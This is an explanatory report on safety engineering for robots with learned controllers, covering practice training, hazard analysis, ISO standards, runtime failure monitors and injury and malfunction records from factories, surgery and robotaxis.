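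Other projects try to automate the corrections. The software in *UniIntervene* (2026) detects a sustained fall in the predicted chance of success and then hands control to a recovery program. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), measures both the success rate and the amount of human intervention. This tests practice more fairly than the success rate alone, because a method can reach a high success rate by using more of an expert's time.

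The practised skills still worked in some new conditions. Lei and colleagues found that their pouring robot, trained with nuts, succeeded in 90% of attempts with water. Success with towels fell to 80% when their shape was unfamiliar. The juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing or being retrained for the new place. But when the researchers changed the shape and size of the container for pouring, success was only 60%, even after one to three hours of further training. Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, an encouraging result, though from only one home.

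*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's own results from a broader test, in which the success rate was much lower. The company's humanoids completed 56% of attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. The tasks differ from those in the practice studies, so the gap between 56% and 98% does not measure the effect of moving to a new home. Still, success above 95% on a practised task is a poor guide to how a robot will perform in an unfamiliar home.

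Engineers can therefore train a robot to do one task in one setting very reliably, but this takes roughly ten to several hundred robot-hours and regular human attention. That may be worthwhile for a factory that packs the same phone all year. For a home with 200 different jobs, 12 hours of practice on each would take 2,400 robot-hours, and some jobs would need more after a change of container. A fleet of robots could divide the practice by sharing experience. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) takes this approach with a single controller for many tasks, and describes it as an open problem to improve such a controller from fleet experience without losing its generality.

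## Safeguards around a learned controller

Practice makes a robot's mistakes rarer, but it doesn't rule out dangerous ones. Engineers add safeguards where a mistake could injure someone, such as when a home robot carries a pan of hot oil from the hob to the counter in a house with a small child. These safeguards should work even when the controller is wrong. Most of the standard methods for designing them assume that engineers can divide a machine into parts and say what each part should do, which is only partly possible with a learned controller.

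### Standard methods applied to a hot pan

Engineers begin with written requirements, such as "keep the pan within 10 degrees of level" and "set it down only on a heatproof surface out of a child's reach". They trace each requirement to the components or lines of code that fulfil it. With a learned controller, they can still write the requirements and test the whole robot against them, but they can't trace a requirement any further than the neural network, because no identifiable part of the network keeps the pan level. "Out of a child's reach" is also hard to define, since it depends on the child's height and whether there is a chair nearby.

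In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the parts, the ways each can fail and the consequences. Part of the list for this robot might look like this:

| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper motor | Loses power | The pan falls | A spring that keeps the gripper closed |
| Tilt sensor | Reading sticks | The pan tips unnoticed | A second sensor for comparison |
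| Camera | Steam covers the lens | The robot misjudges the edge of the counter | A check for blurred images |
| Learned controller | Any wrong movement | Anything from a short delay to a spill | Unclear |

The last row is too vague to be much help. Agia writes that designers may find it difficult or impossible to anticipate how learned controllers will fail. Engineers can make some progress by listing harmful movements instead of their causes, such as moving too fast, letting go too early or putting the pan in the wrong place. They then know what to guard against, but not how often it will happen.

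A fault tree starts from the feared outcome, here hot oil reaching the child, and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose that the pan has to tip, the child has to be close by, and the safety stop has to fail. The gripper tips the pan on one trip in a million, and the controller does so on one trip in 10,000. If the child is nearby on one trip in 50 and the stop fails one time in 100, the risk per trip is

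(0.000001 + 0.0001) × 1/50 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 50 million.

This calculation assumes that the events are independent, but the controller may fail more often when a child runs through the kitchen if its training data lack such scenes. If it tips the pan on one in 500 trips when a child is nearby, the risk is 20 times higher, about 1 in 2.5 million. A fault tree needs the probability of each event under the relevant conditions, which engineers seldom know for a learned controller.

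Redundancy, or having more than one part that can do a job, gives little protection against a common-cause failure like the one that brought down both Amazon drones. Two learned controllers that each make a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 might share a tenth of those mistakes, perhaps because the same type of pan was missing from their training data. They would then both be wrong on about one trip in 10,000. Shared weaknesses are plausible, since moving the camera sharply lowered the average success rate of the ten models in the LIBERO-Plus tests.

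Comparing two controllers is also harder than comparing two sensors. Two working tilt sensors should give the same reading, but one good controller may steer left around a chair while another steers right. Their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong, and averaging their movements would send the robot into the chair.

Component testing works only if parts behave the same way alone as they do in the finished machine. Engineers can run a gripper motor for thousands of cycles and use its measured failure rate in calculations for the whole robot. They can't do the same with a piece of a neural network, which has no separate job to test. Even the whole controller may behave differently once it is on the robot. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, explain that a large vision-language-action model constantly moves its parameters through memory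 that the sensors also use. Competition for that memory can delay commands past their deadlines, and an overheated processor can slow down. A controller that passed its tests on a desktop computer may then react too late to a tipping pan.

Change control requires engineers to record every change, work out what it affects and repeat the relevant tests. The record-keeping works for learned controllers too. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, sends software, learned models and calibrations to its robots through a system that makes changes auditable. But it is hard to work out which of the robot's movements retraining has changed.

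### Safety functions outside the controller

Safety standards for industrial robots largely avoid these difficulties by putting safety in separate, simpler functions, such as one that cuts the power when someone opens a gate. The controller can command any movement, and the safety function intervenes if the movement breaks a limit. Engineers then need to show that the safety function is dependable, which is much easier than showing that the controller is.

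The main standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the old edition set one level of dependability for all safety-related control functions. The new edition largely drops that rule and gives each function a default level, which a designer can change after a more thorough risk assessment. The levels, defined in ISO 13849, run from a to e. The default is c for an emergency stop. It is d for a protective stop, which a safety device such as a gate switch triggers, and for the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second.

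Performance level d means a dangerous failure rate between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, or one failure in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. A dangerous failure means the safety function would not work if someone needed it. It can hurt someone only if they need the function before the fault is found.

Engineers don't have to test for centuries to support such a figure, because they can calculate it from the failure rates of simple parts. Suppose either of two switches can cut the power to the motors. Each sticks once in 100,000 hours on average, and the robot checks both every 24 hours. The rate at which both stick independently between checks is about

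(1/100,000)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If 2% of the failures have a cause that disables both switches, such as overheating, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the pair's failure rate. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly all of it from the shared cause, which is within level d. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-controls maker KEBA, lists a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as one way to meet the revised minimum requirements, and this pair of switches would be below that limit.

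The calculation works because switches have long service records and wear out more or less at random. A learned controller has no comparable parts, and its mistakes are not random in the same way. If it misjudges a glass lid under a certain lamp, it may do so every time.

### What speed, force and distance limits miss

ISO 10218 also covers robots that share a space with people. One approach is to monitor the distance to the nearest person and stop the robot before they can touch. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

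person's speed × time the robot needs to stop + distance the robot travels while stopping.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second are heading towards each other. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3 metres before the robot stops. The robot must therefore begin this process when the person is at least 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement error.

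The other main approach allows contact but limits how hard it can be. According to IBF Solutions, the standard distinguishes between trapping a person's hand and pushing an arm that can move away. It limits both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters more for broad surfaces such as padded robot arms.

Suppose the robot puts the pan on the front edge of the counter with the handle sticking out. It moves slowly, touches nobody and stays two metres from the child. Ten minutes after the robot leaves the kitchen, the child pulls the handle and is burned, even though every safety function worked correctly. The limits also don't prevent a robot from leaving the hob on or putting the pan on a plastic tray. A light touch from the pan could cause a burn even if its force is far below the limit.

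Engineers could add a rule that the robot may put hot pans only on the back of the hob. A simple safety function could enforce this rule if the hob's position never changed and a heat sensor in the gripper detected hot objects. A general rule against putting dangerous things within a child's reach would need software that recognises dangers, children and things a child could climb on. That software would probably be learned, so engineers would again have to show that a learned system is reliable.

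AI is already used for a simpler safety task, detecting people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the new Digit 5 uses AI and additional sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in safety functions. Agility wants developers to measure how often such AI fails, and to keep checking it after release for situations they had not expected. This is sensible, but neither source reports how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person.

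In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including collisions and falls. Fewer dealt with standards, and researchers had been slow to adapt to the important ones.

The standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products, so it doesn't cover the robot with the pan. The relevant standard is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, covers mobile servant robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. A separate household standard, IEC 63682, reached the draft stage in January, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026). In December 2026 China opened a week of public comment on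 plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting power usually makes a factory arm safe, because brakes hold its joints in place. But a two-legged robot has to adjust its balance constantly to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a safety vendor, points out that cutting power makes such a robot fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

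A rough calculation shows why. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second,

about 28 times the reduced speed limit for industrial robots. A real humanoid would partly crumple at the joints, so the figure is only a guide. But it might weigh 68 kilograms, and in the kitchen it would also be holding hot oil.

A safeguard on an earlier version of Agility Robotics' Digit robot created a new danger. Agility writes that the safety controller was a separate unit outside the robot's body, and that the robot fell if the two lost contact. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot. This controller meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before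 the power goes off. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

A category 1 stop works only if the robot can still balance. If a broken leg motor or a fault in the balance software triggers the stop, the robot may fall even if the power stays on. The safety function therefore needs working motors, motion sensors and balance software during the stop, as well as a switch. The level d rating of Digit's safety controller doesn't by itself show that the whole robot will stay upright.

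Sitting down solves part of the problem because a seated robot needs little or no power to stay stable, but getting there takes time and clear floor space. A robot holding a hot pan would also have to keep it level on the way down. A wide, wheeled base would avoid most of these problems, but it would struggle with stairs and narrow spaces. According to Claims Journal, humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a greater risk to people nearby.

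No finished ISO safety standard yet deals specifically with industrial robots that have to balance. The British manufacturing association MTA circulated the proposal for one, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industry. Work on the new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication would come around mid-2028.

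According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft in June 2026, and consultation on it had begun. It applies to robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even the finished standard would not apply to a humanoid in a home kitchen. A planned second part will deal with installing the robots in those workplaces.

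### How runtime monitors detect trouble

Fixed limits can't catch every wrong movement, so researchers also build runtime monitors, which are programs that watch the controller and raise an alarm when failure looks likely. Agia describes one called Sentinel, which combines two checks.

One check compares the controller's successive plans. Suppose the controller plans 16 movements and the robot carries out eight before the controller plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so they should roughly agree. If successive plans alternate between passing a chair on the left and on the right, the robot may hit the chair.

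A single pair of plans can differ by chance, because many learned controllers choose at random among several good routes. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of possible plans each time and measures how far the old and new batches differ. It adds these differences together:

score = difference 1 + difference 2 + … + latest difference.

The monitor keeps a running total, so it can detect both a sudden change and a slight but persistent wobble. To set the alarm threshold, engineers record the final total from each successful attempt and choose a value that 95% of these totals stay below. About 5% of successes on similar attempts should then cause a false alarm.

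The other check is meant to detect a robot that consistently carries out a bad plan, such as one that stands still or drops the pan and continues without it. Sentinel sends a vision-language model the camera images so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model classifies the robot as making progress or failing. It needs the sequence of images to do this. In a simulated box-closing task, a model given only one image classified every attempt as a failure.

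Comparing plans caught 99% of failures in the box-closing task and raised false alarms in 6% of successes. Three other methods, which looked for unfamiliar camera images, raised an alarm in every successful attempt with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. So an unfamiliar scene is a poor sign of failure when the controller can cope with it. In tests where most failures were of the consistent kind, comparing plans caught only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

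Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. It caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, and the 95% interval for false alarms runs from 2% to 40%. The threshold also came from only ten successful attempts. If all attempts are equally likely to have the highest score, the chance that a new success exceeds the highest of n earlier ones is

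1 ÷ (n + 1),

or 9% for ten attempts. Limiting false alarms to 5% in this way takes at least 19 successful attempts, and limiting them to 0.1% takes 999.

The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. A robot moving at only 250 millimetres per second covers 3.5 metres in that time. Newer models may be faster or more accurate, but Agia relies on the plan comparison for failures that need a quick response. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, and it isn't guaranteed to catch any particular share of them. Sentinel might also miss the pan on the edge of the counter, because the successive plans could agree perfectly and, if the instruction was only to put the pan on the counter, the robot would have made good progress.

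Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, designed a monitor for longer tasks. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes certain movements. The monitor works in four steps:

1. The world model takes in eight recent camera images and the controller's next planned movements.
2. It predicts what should happen next, as a list of numbers rather than a picture.
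3. A second network reads all the predictions so far and gives a failure score between 0 and 1.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold that varies over the course of the task.

The second network needs the history because the same scene can be good or bad at different times. A pan on the hob is normal before the robot tries to lift it, but afterwards it suggests that the lift failed. The network learns from complete attempts that people have marked only as successes or failures, so nobody has to identify the moment when a failed attempt went wrong.

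The threshold at each moment is

average score of successful attempts + q × their usual spread.

Engineers use a separate set of successful attempts to choose q, to keep false alarms below a target. The method allows higher scores at points where successful attempts normally vary more.

The table shows the simulation results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.50.

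| Test | Average length | Foresight | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The advantage over other methods was largest on the longest tasks, but accuracy was also lowest there. On those household tasks, the best result came from a false-alarm target of 20%. If the monitor's false-alarm rate was exactly 20%, a balanced accuracy of 0.78 would mean that it caught 76% of failures. The target for the two shorter tests was 2%. By the formula above, guaranteeing that rate requires at least 49 successful attempts. The data split left roughly 26 for LIBERO-Long, so the actual false-alarm rate there could be higher than 2%.

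A monitor may also stop working well when the controller changes. In tests on a real robot arm, the monitor Foresight was trained on attempts by one controller, ACT, and tested on another, π0.5. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the monitor treated recovery as failure, because π0.5 sometimes recovered from a missed grasp by picking up another object and coming back, while ACT did not. When the monitor was trained on π0.5 and tested on ACT, its balanced accuracy was 0.82. A company that retrains its robot to recover from mistakes may therefore have to retrain and retest the monitor too.

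The Foresight monitor takes about 183 milliseconds to process each set of images and planned movements on an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre processor. That is fast enough for a slow robot, but the computer inside the robot would take longer. If the monitor shares that computer with the controller, an overload could delay both.

### Why most alarms can be false

Alarms look more trustworthy in tests than they would be at work, because researchers include many failures in their tests. Half of the BEHAVIOR-1K attempts failed. At that rate, if a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successes, about 95% of its alarms would be real.

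Now suppose the robot fails in only one attempt out of 200. In 20,000 attempts it fails 100 times, and the monitor catches 90 of those failures. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the 19,900 successes, or 995 times. The share of alarms that are real is

90 ÷ (90 + 995) ≈ 8.3%,

or about one in 12. The monitor has not become worse. There are simply so many successes that even a small share of them produces more alarms than the failures do.

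Improving the controller lowers the share of alarms that are real. If it fails once in 2,000 attempts and the monitor stays the same, only about one alarm in 112 is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the original failure rate, the monitor would have to raise false alarms in no more than 0.45% of successes and still catch 90% of failures. That is difficult because raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the monitor miss more failures.

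If a home robot makes 40 attempts a day, the family would get about two false alarms a day and one real alarm every five or six days. They might soon start to dismiss the alarms without looking.

A monitor can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. In this example, it reduces uncaught failures from one in 200 attempts to one in 2,000. If stopping always prevents the harm, it is justified when a failure would be more than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The robot should therefore stop for the hot pan, since burning a child is far worse than letting 12 dinners go cold. It can keep folding a T-shirt, because a bad fold does little harm. A general-purpose robot would need different alarm thresholds for different tasks.

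### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot then does something safer. Freezing is reasonable when the robot is holding a T-shirt, but if it freezes while holding a hot pan, a child could walk into the pan. Putting the pan back on the hob may be better, but that relies on the controller just after the monitor has detected a problem with it. A hand-written program could instead retrace the recorded path to the hob, which would work if the path was still clear and the pan was still level. Moving can also be the wrong choice, as it was when the Cruise car restarted after its collision.

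Engineers therefore have to choose a safe way to stop at each stage of the job. Before the robot lifts the pan, it can let go and back away. Halfway across the kitchen, it needs a clear, heatproof place to put the pan down, and it should have identified one before setting off.

Many companies also have a person who can take over remotely. With the same monitor, 1,000 home robots making 40 attempts a day each would raise about 2,170 alarms a day. At two minutes per alarm, that is 72 hours of work, or nine people on eight-hour shifts. Many of the alarms would come around dinner time, when people cook, so the company would need more than nine people, or some robots would have to wait.

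A robot's network connection can also fail. Bogle and Corpuz describe robots as computers on unreliable wireless networks and note that movement makes the connection less stable. They rank fast recovery above preventing failures. That makes sense in a warehouse, where a stopped robot mainly causes delays, but fast recovery can't undo an injury such as a burn.

A remote person is also too slow to catch a tipping pan, because they must first look at the images and work out what is happening. They are more useful after the robot has stopped safely by itself and needs a decision on whether to continue. Even then they can make mistakes. One remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. A robot carrying a pan could therefore enforce its own tilt and speed limits regardless of what the remote person tells it to do.

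## Injury, fault and recall records of robots at work

Factories have relied on fences, gates and emergency stops for decades, so their accident records show how well such safeguards work in daily use. To turn a count of injuries into a rate, one also has to know the exposure, such as robot-hours, surgical operations or miles driven:

injury rate = number of injuries ÷ exposure.

Workplace records seldom measure exposure. Researchers can estimate it for surgical robots from the number of operations, and self-driving cars log their own mileage.

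### Deaths and injuries in workplaces

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. The data came from a government census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched its short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read the matches. The count would have included deaths in which the robot hit no one, such as a fatal fall during maintenance on a robot, but in at least 32 of the 41 cases the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

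Layne believes the search missed some deaths that other words, such as "manipulator", might have found. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that an earlier count by researchers at NIOSH, the US government institute where Layne worked, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is 20 more than Layne found, in a shorter period. There is no agreed definition of a robot, and Layne kept only cases in which the description confirmed that one was involved, so a looser definition could account for the difference. Layne's figure is easier to check because the paper gives the search words and the rules for including a case.

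The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Meanwhile, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, but worldwide installations don't show how many robots were working in the United States or how many people worked near them.

*Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024 and marks nine as fatal, including one death from natural causes. The other eight deaths also average about 1.6 a year, but this is weak evidence that the rate has stayed the same, because the keyword is loose (one of the eight died while lubricating machine rollers) and the list is incomplete.

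Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims to a state insurer that covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers. About 85% of the claims involved only medical care or at most a week off work. The remaining 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs.

Many of these injuries had little to do with a robot's movements. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power at the time. A count of robot-related injuries therefore measures the dangers of working around robots, only some of which come from robot errors.

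Annual claims fell by about half over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed. This is plausible, but they counted total claims rather than claims per robot. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories.

The Ohio data also show that one set of records can miss deaths. Layne found six deaths in the state between 1992 and 2017, but the insurer's records contain only one robot-related death claim between 2001 and 2020. Both figures could be right, because the periods differ and some employers insure themselves.

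OSHA separately collects reports of severe injuries from employers, and 77 of the incidents reported from 2015 to 2022 involved robots. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of these reports, recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, such as a hand. A sensor that stops a robot when a person walks up to it may not react to a hand reaching past a guard. The analysis also recommends that measures to limit harm after contact focus on finger amputations.

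| Record | Count | Who supplies the information | What it can miss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | Officials, usually from at least two documents per death | Cases whose descriptions lack the search words | Not measured |
| OSHA accident search, 2019–2024 | 8 deaths from work accidents among 20 records | The safety regulator | Accidents without the keyword or outside the listed results | Not measured |
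| OSHA severe-injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 incidents | Employers | Minor injuries, and severe ones that employers don't report | Not measured |
| Ohio insurance claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | Workers, employers and the insurer | About a third of workers, and injuries without a claim | Not measured |

Korean data allow a rough comparison by exposure. According to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, 369 accidents injured robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 355 happened in manufacturing, which used 89% of industrial robots, and 14 happened in services and construction. If the remaining 11% of robots were all in those two sectors, the ratio of accidents per robot is

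(355 ÷ 0.89) ÷ (14 ÷ 0.11) ≈ 3.

Manufacturing had about three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. The estimate is imprecise because only 14 accidents happened outside manufacturing. Factory robots may also work longer hours or handle heavier loads, so the higher rate doesn't show that factories are more careless.

### How a small stoppage leads to an injury

Someone was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study. The descriptions give the type of maintenance for 17 of them, and in 12 of those the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of eight of the 19 earlier deaths and 16 of the 22 later ones. This may not be a real increase, because the later descriptions were more detailed.

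The first known death caused by a robot in the United States also followed a minor problem. In January 1979, robotic vehicles weighing a ton each were storing and fetching parts at a Ford factory in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that Robert Williams was sent to collect parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a problem. He climbed to the third level of the storage rack, where a vehicle's arm crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* instead attributes his entry to the robot being too slow. In both accounts, a person entered the path of a running machine because the robot was not doing its ordinary work well enough. The robot kept working, and half an hour passed before anyone found Williams.

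A wrong stock count, or a dirty sensor that stops a production line, can hurt someone indirectly if they go in to deal with the problem and the machine moves. Factories try to prevent this with a procedure called lockout/tagout. Workers cut the power, and each puts a padlock and a label on the switch so that nobody can restart the machine while they are inside.

Workers often skip this procedure. In June 2016, when an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA's car-parts factory in Alabama, a 20-year-old worker and three colleagues entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, according to the US Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). The US Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers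 entered robot cells without locking off the power at least five times in front of supervisors, and supervisors did so twice themselves. Ajin had written the required procedures but had not enforced them effectively for at least two years. The company pleaded guilty and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution.

Other accidents happened after a robot had stopped as intended. In December 2024, entrance sensors stopped a robot when an 18-year-old went into its enclosure to work on a sensor. A coworker who didn't know he was still inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed the 18-year-old, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*. The entrance sensors didn't prevent a restart, but a padlock on the power switch would have.

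Locking off the power can't protect someone who needs to see the robot move. In March 2018, a 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, then asked the operator to restart them to check the repair. The robots completed two cycles without a problem. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's area, and its descending arm struck the employee's head. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives this account based on OSHA's file. This kind of test needs a different safeguard, such as a place to watch from outside the cell.

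Some people survived similar accidents. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* describes a 2017 accident in which a worker entered a cell to adjust guide rails, and the robot started its cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor. In 2020 another worker broke a leg while adjusting a sensor, according to OSHA. A person can also start a robot's movement by accident. NIOSH investigated a 1999 death in which a worker's foot tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform came down on him.

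In two early surveys that the CDC, the US public health agency, described, the largest share of robot injuries in both Japan and Sweden happened while people were programming or repairing the robot, which often requires them to be close to it. Unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of the injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden.

Because stoppages bring people within reach, an unreliable robot can be dangerous even if it always stops when something goes wrong. Suppose a production line stops ten times a shift, and workers go in without locking off the power half the time. If one such entry in 100,000 ends in an injury, the expected number of injuries per shift is

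10 × 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000 shifts. A company with 1,000 lines, each running two shifts a day, would have an injury every ten days. Halving the number of stoppages would halve the number of injuries, even if the robot's movements were no safer. Frequent stoppages may also make people less careful. If it takes two minutes to lock off the power and ten seconds to free a stuck part, workers under pressure will be tempted to skip the lock.

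Robots with learned controllers still need a lot of human help. At the rate Tommoro Robotics measured for its humanoid, an eight-hour shift would include about 210 interventions. If a person had to reach into the robot's workspace each time, every intervention would risk injury. Restarting the robot remotely would avoid much of this risk, if the operator could be sure that nobody was nearby.

### Malfunctions of surgical robots

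With most surgical robots, the surgeon moves a set of controls, and the robot's arms reproduce those movements with small instruments inside the patient. Records of these robots' malfunctions therefore provide little evidence about learned controllers, but they show what can go wrong with complex robots that work in contact with people.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used language-processing software to sort reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of problems with medical devices. According to a later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, the study found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions, from an estimated 1.75 million operations. The most common specific malfunctions were mechanical or electrical.

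| Malfunction | Share |
|---|---|
| Pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient | 14.7% |
| Electric arcs | 10.5% |
| Instruments activated unintentionally | 8.6% |
| System or software errors | 5.0% |
| Video or imaging problems | 2.6% |

Software may fail often even though software errors make up a small share of the hospital reports. *Learning from Fleet Experience* found that most of its robots' faults began in computers or networks. It recorded every fault that interrupted the work, while hospitals are more likely to report a problem that endangers a patient. A brief network failure would probably appear only in the paper's record.

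From 2007 onwards, reports of injury or death in the database averaged a fairly stable 83.4 per 100,000 operations, with a 95% interval of 74.2 to 92.7. That interval doesn't account for missing reports. If hospitals and manufacturers reported only one injury or death in five, the true rate would be about 417 per 100,000. The reported rate can also overstate the harm caused by robots, because a patient can die during a robotic operation from another cause. This rate also isn't enough to determine whether robotic surgery is safer than conventional surgery, which would require comparing similar patients having similar operations.

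The review reports 106.3 adverse events per 100,000 operations in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots most, and 232.9 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery. Both figures exceed the overall rate of injury and death, so they must include other events. Surgeons may have less practice with robots in the second group, but those operations may also be riskier with any technique.

When a surgical robot malfunctions, a trained team is present and can often carry on without it. Surgeons switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of the adverse events and restarted the system in 3.1%. A family would have no trained team to take over if their home robot stopped while carrying a hot pan.

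Newer studies of the same database also found many hardware problems. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, examined 521 reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. Of the 546 events in those reports, 304 were hardware failures during the operation. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, found reports since 2014 attributing 31 complications of at least moderate severity to robotic staplers. They could not calculate a complication rate because they did not know how often surgeons used the staplers.

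### Low crash rates and repeated errors

Self-driving cars record the distance they travel, so their crashes per mile are easy to calculate. Comparing that rate with human drivers' is harder. A robotaxi company can record every light contact, while people often don't report a scraped bumper. Counting every contact for robotaxis but only police-reported crashes for people would make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are. Robotaxis can also look safer than they are if they avoid bad weather or difficult roads that the human figures include. A fair comparison uses the same definition of a crash, similar roads and similar conditions.

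Even a fair average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose human drivers are involved in 77 injuries per 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet in 20. The robotaxis meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally drive past it one time in 150. That makes one violation every

10,000 × 150 = 1.5 million miles,

which is close to the rate at which Waymo's cars received school-bus citations in the autumn of 2025. If one violation in 1,000 injures a child, the flaw adds about 0.07 injuries per 100 million miles. The fleet's total rises from 20 to 20.07, a change that nobody would notice in the crash statistics.

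Suppose also that human drivers illegally pass a stopped school bus one time in 1,000. The robotaxis would then be almost seven times as likely to do so, although their overall injury rate is about a quarter of the human rate. A city could reasonably welcome the fleet and still keep it away from schools until the company fixes the flaw.

Errors in a shared program also tend to recur where the triggering situation is common. An average over Waymo's whole fleet would obscure the school-bus violations in Austin because it would cover many cities and millions of miles. To find such errors, regulators need rates for particular situations, such as violations per school bus encountered, as well as crashes per mile.

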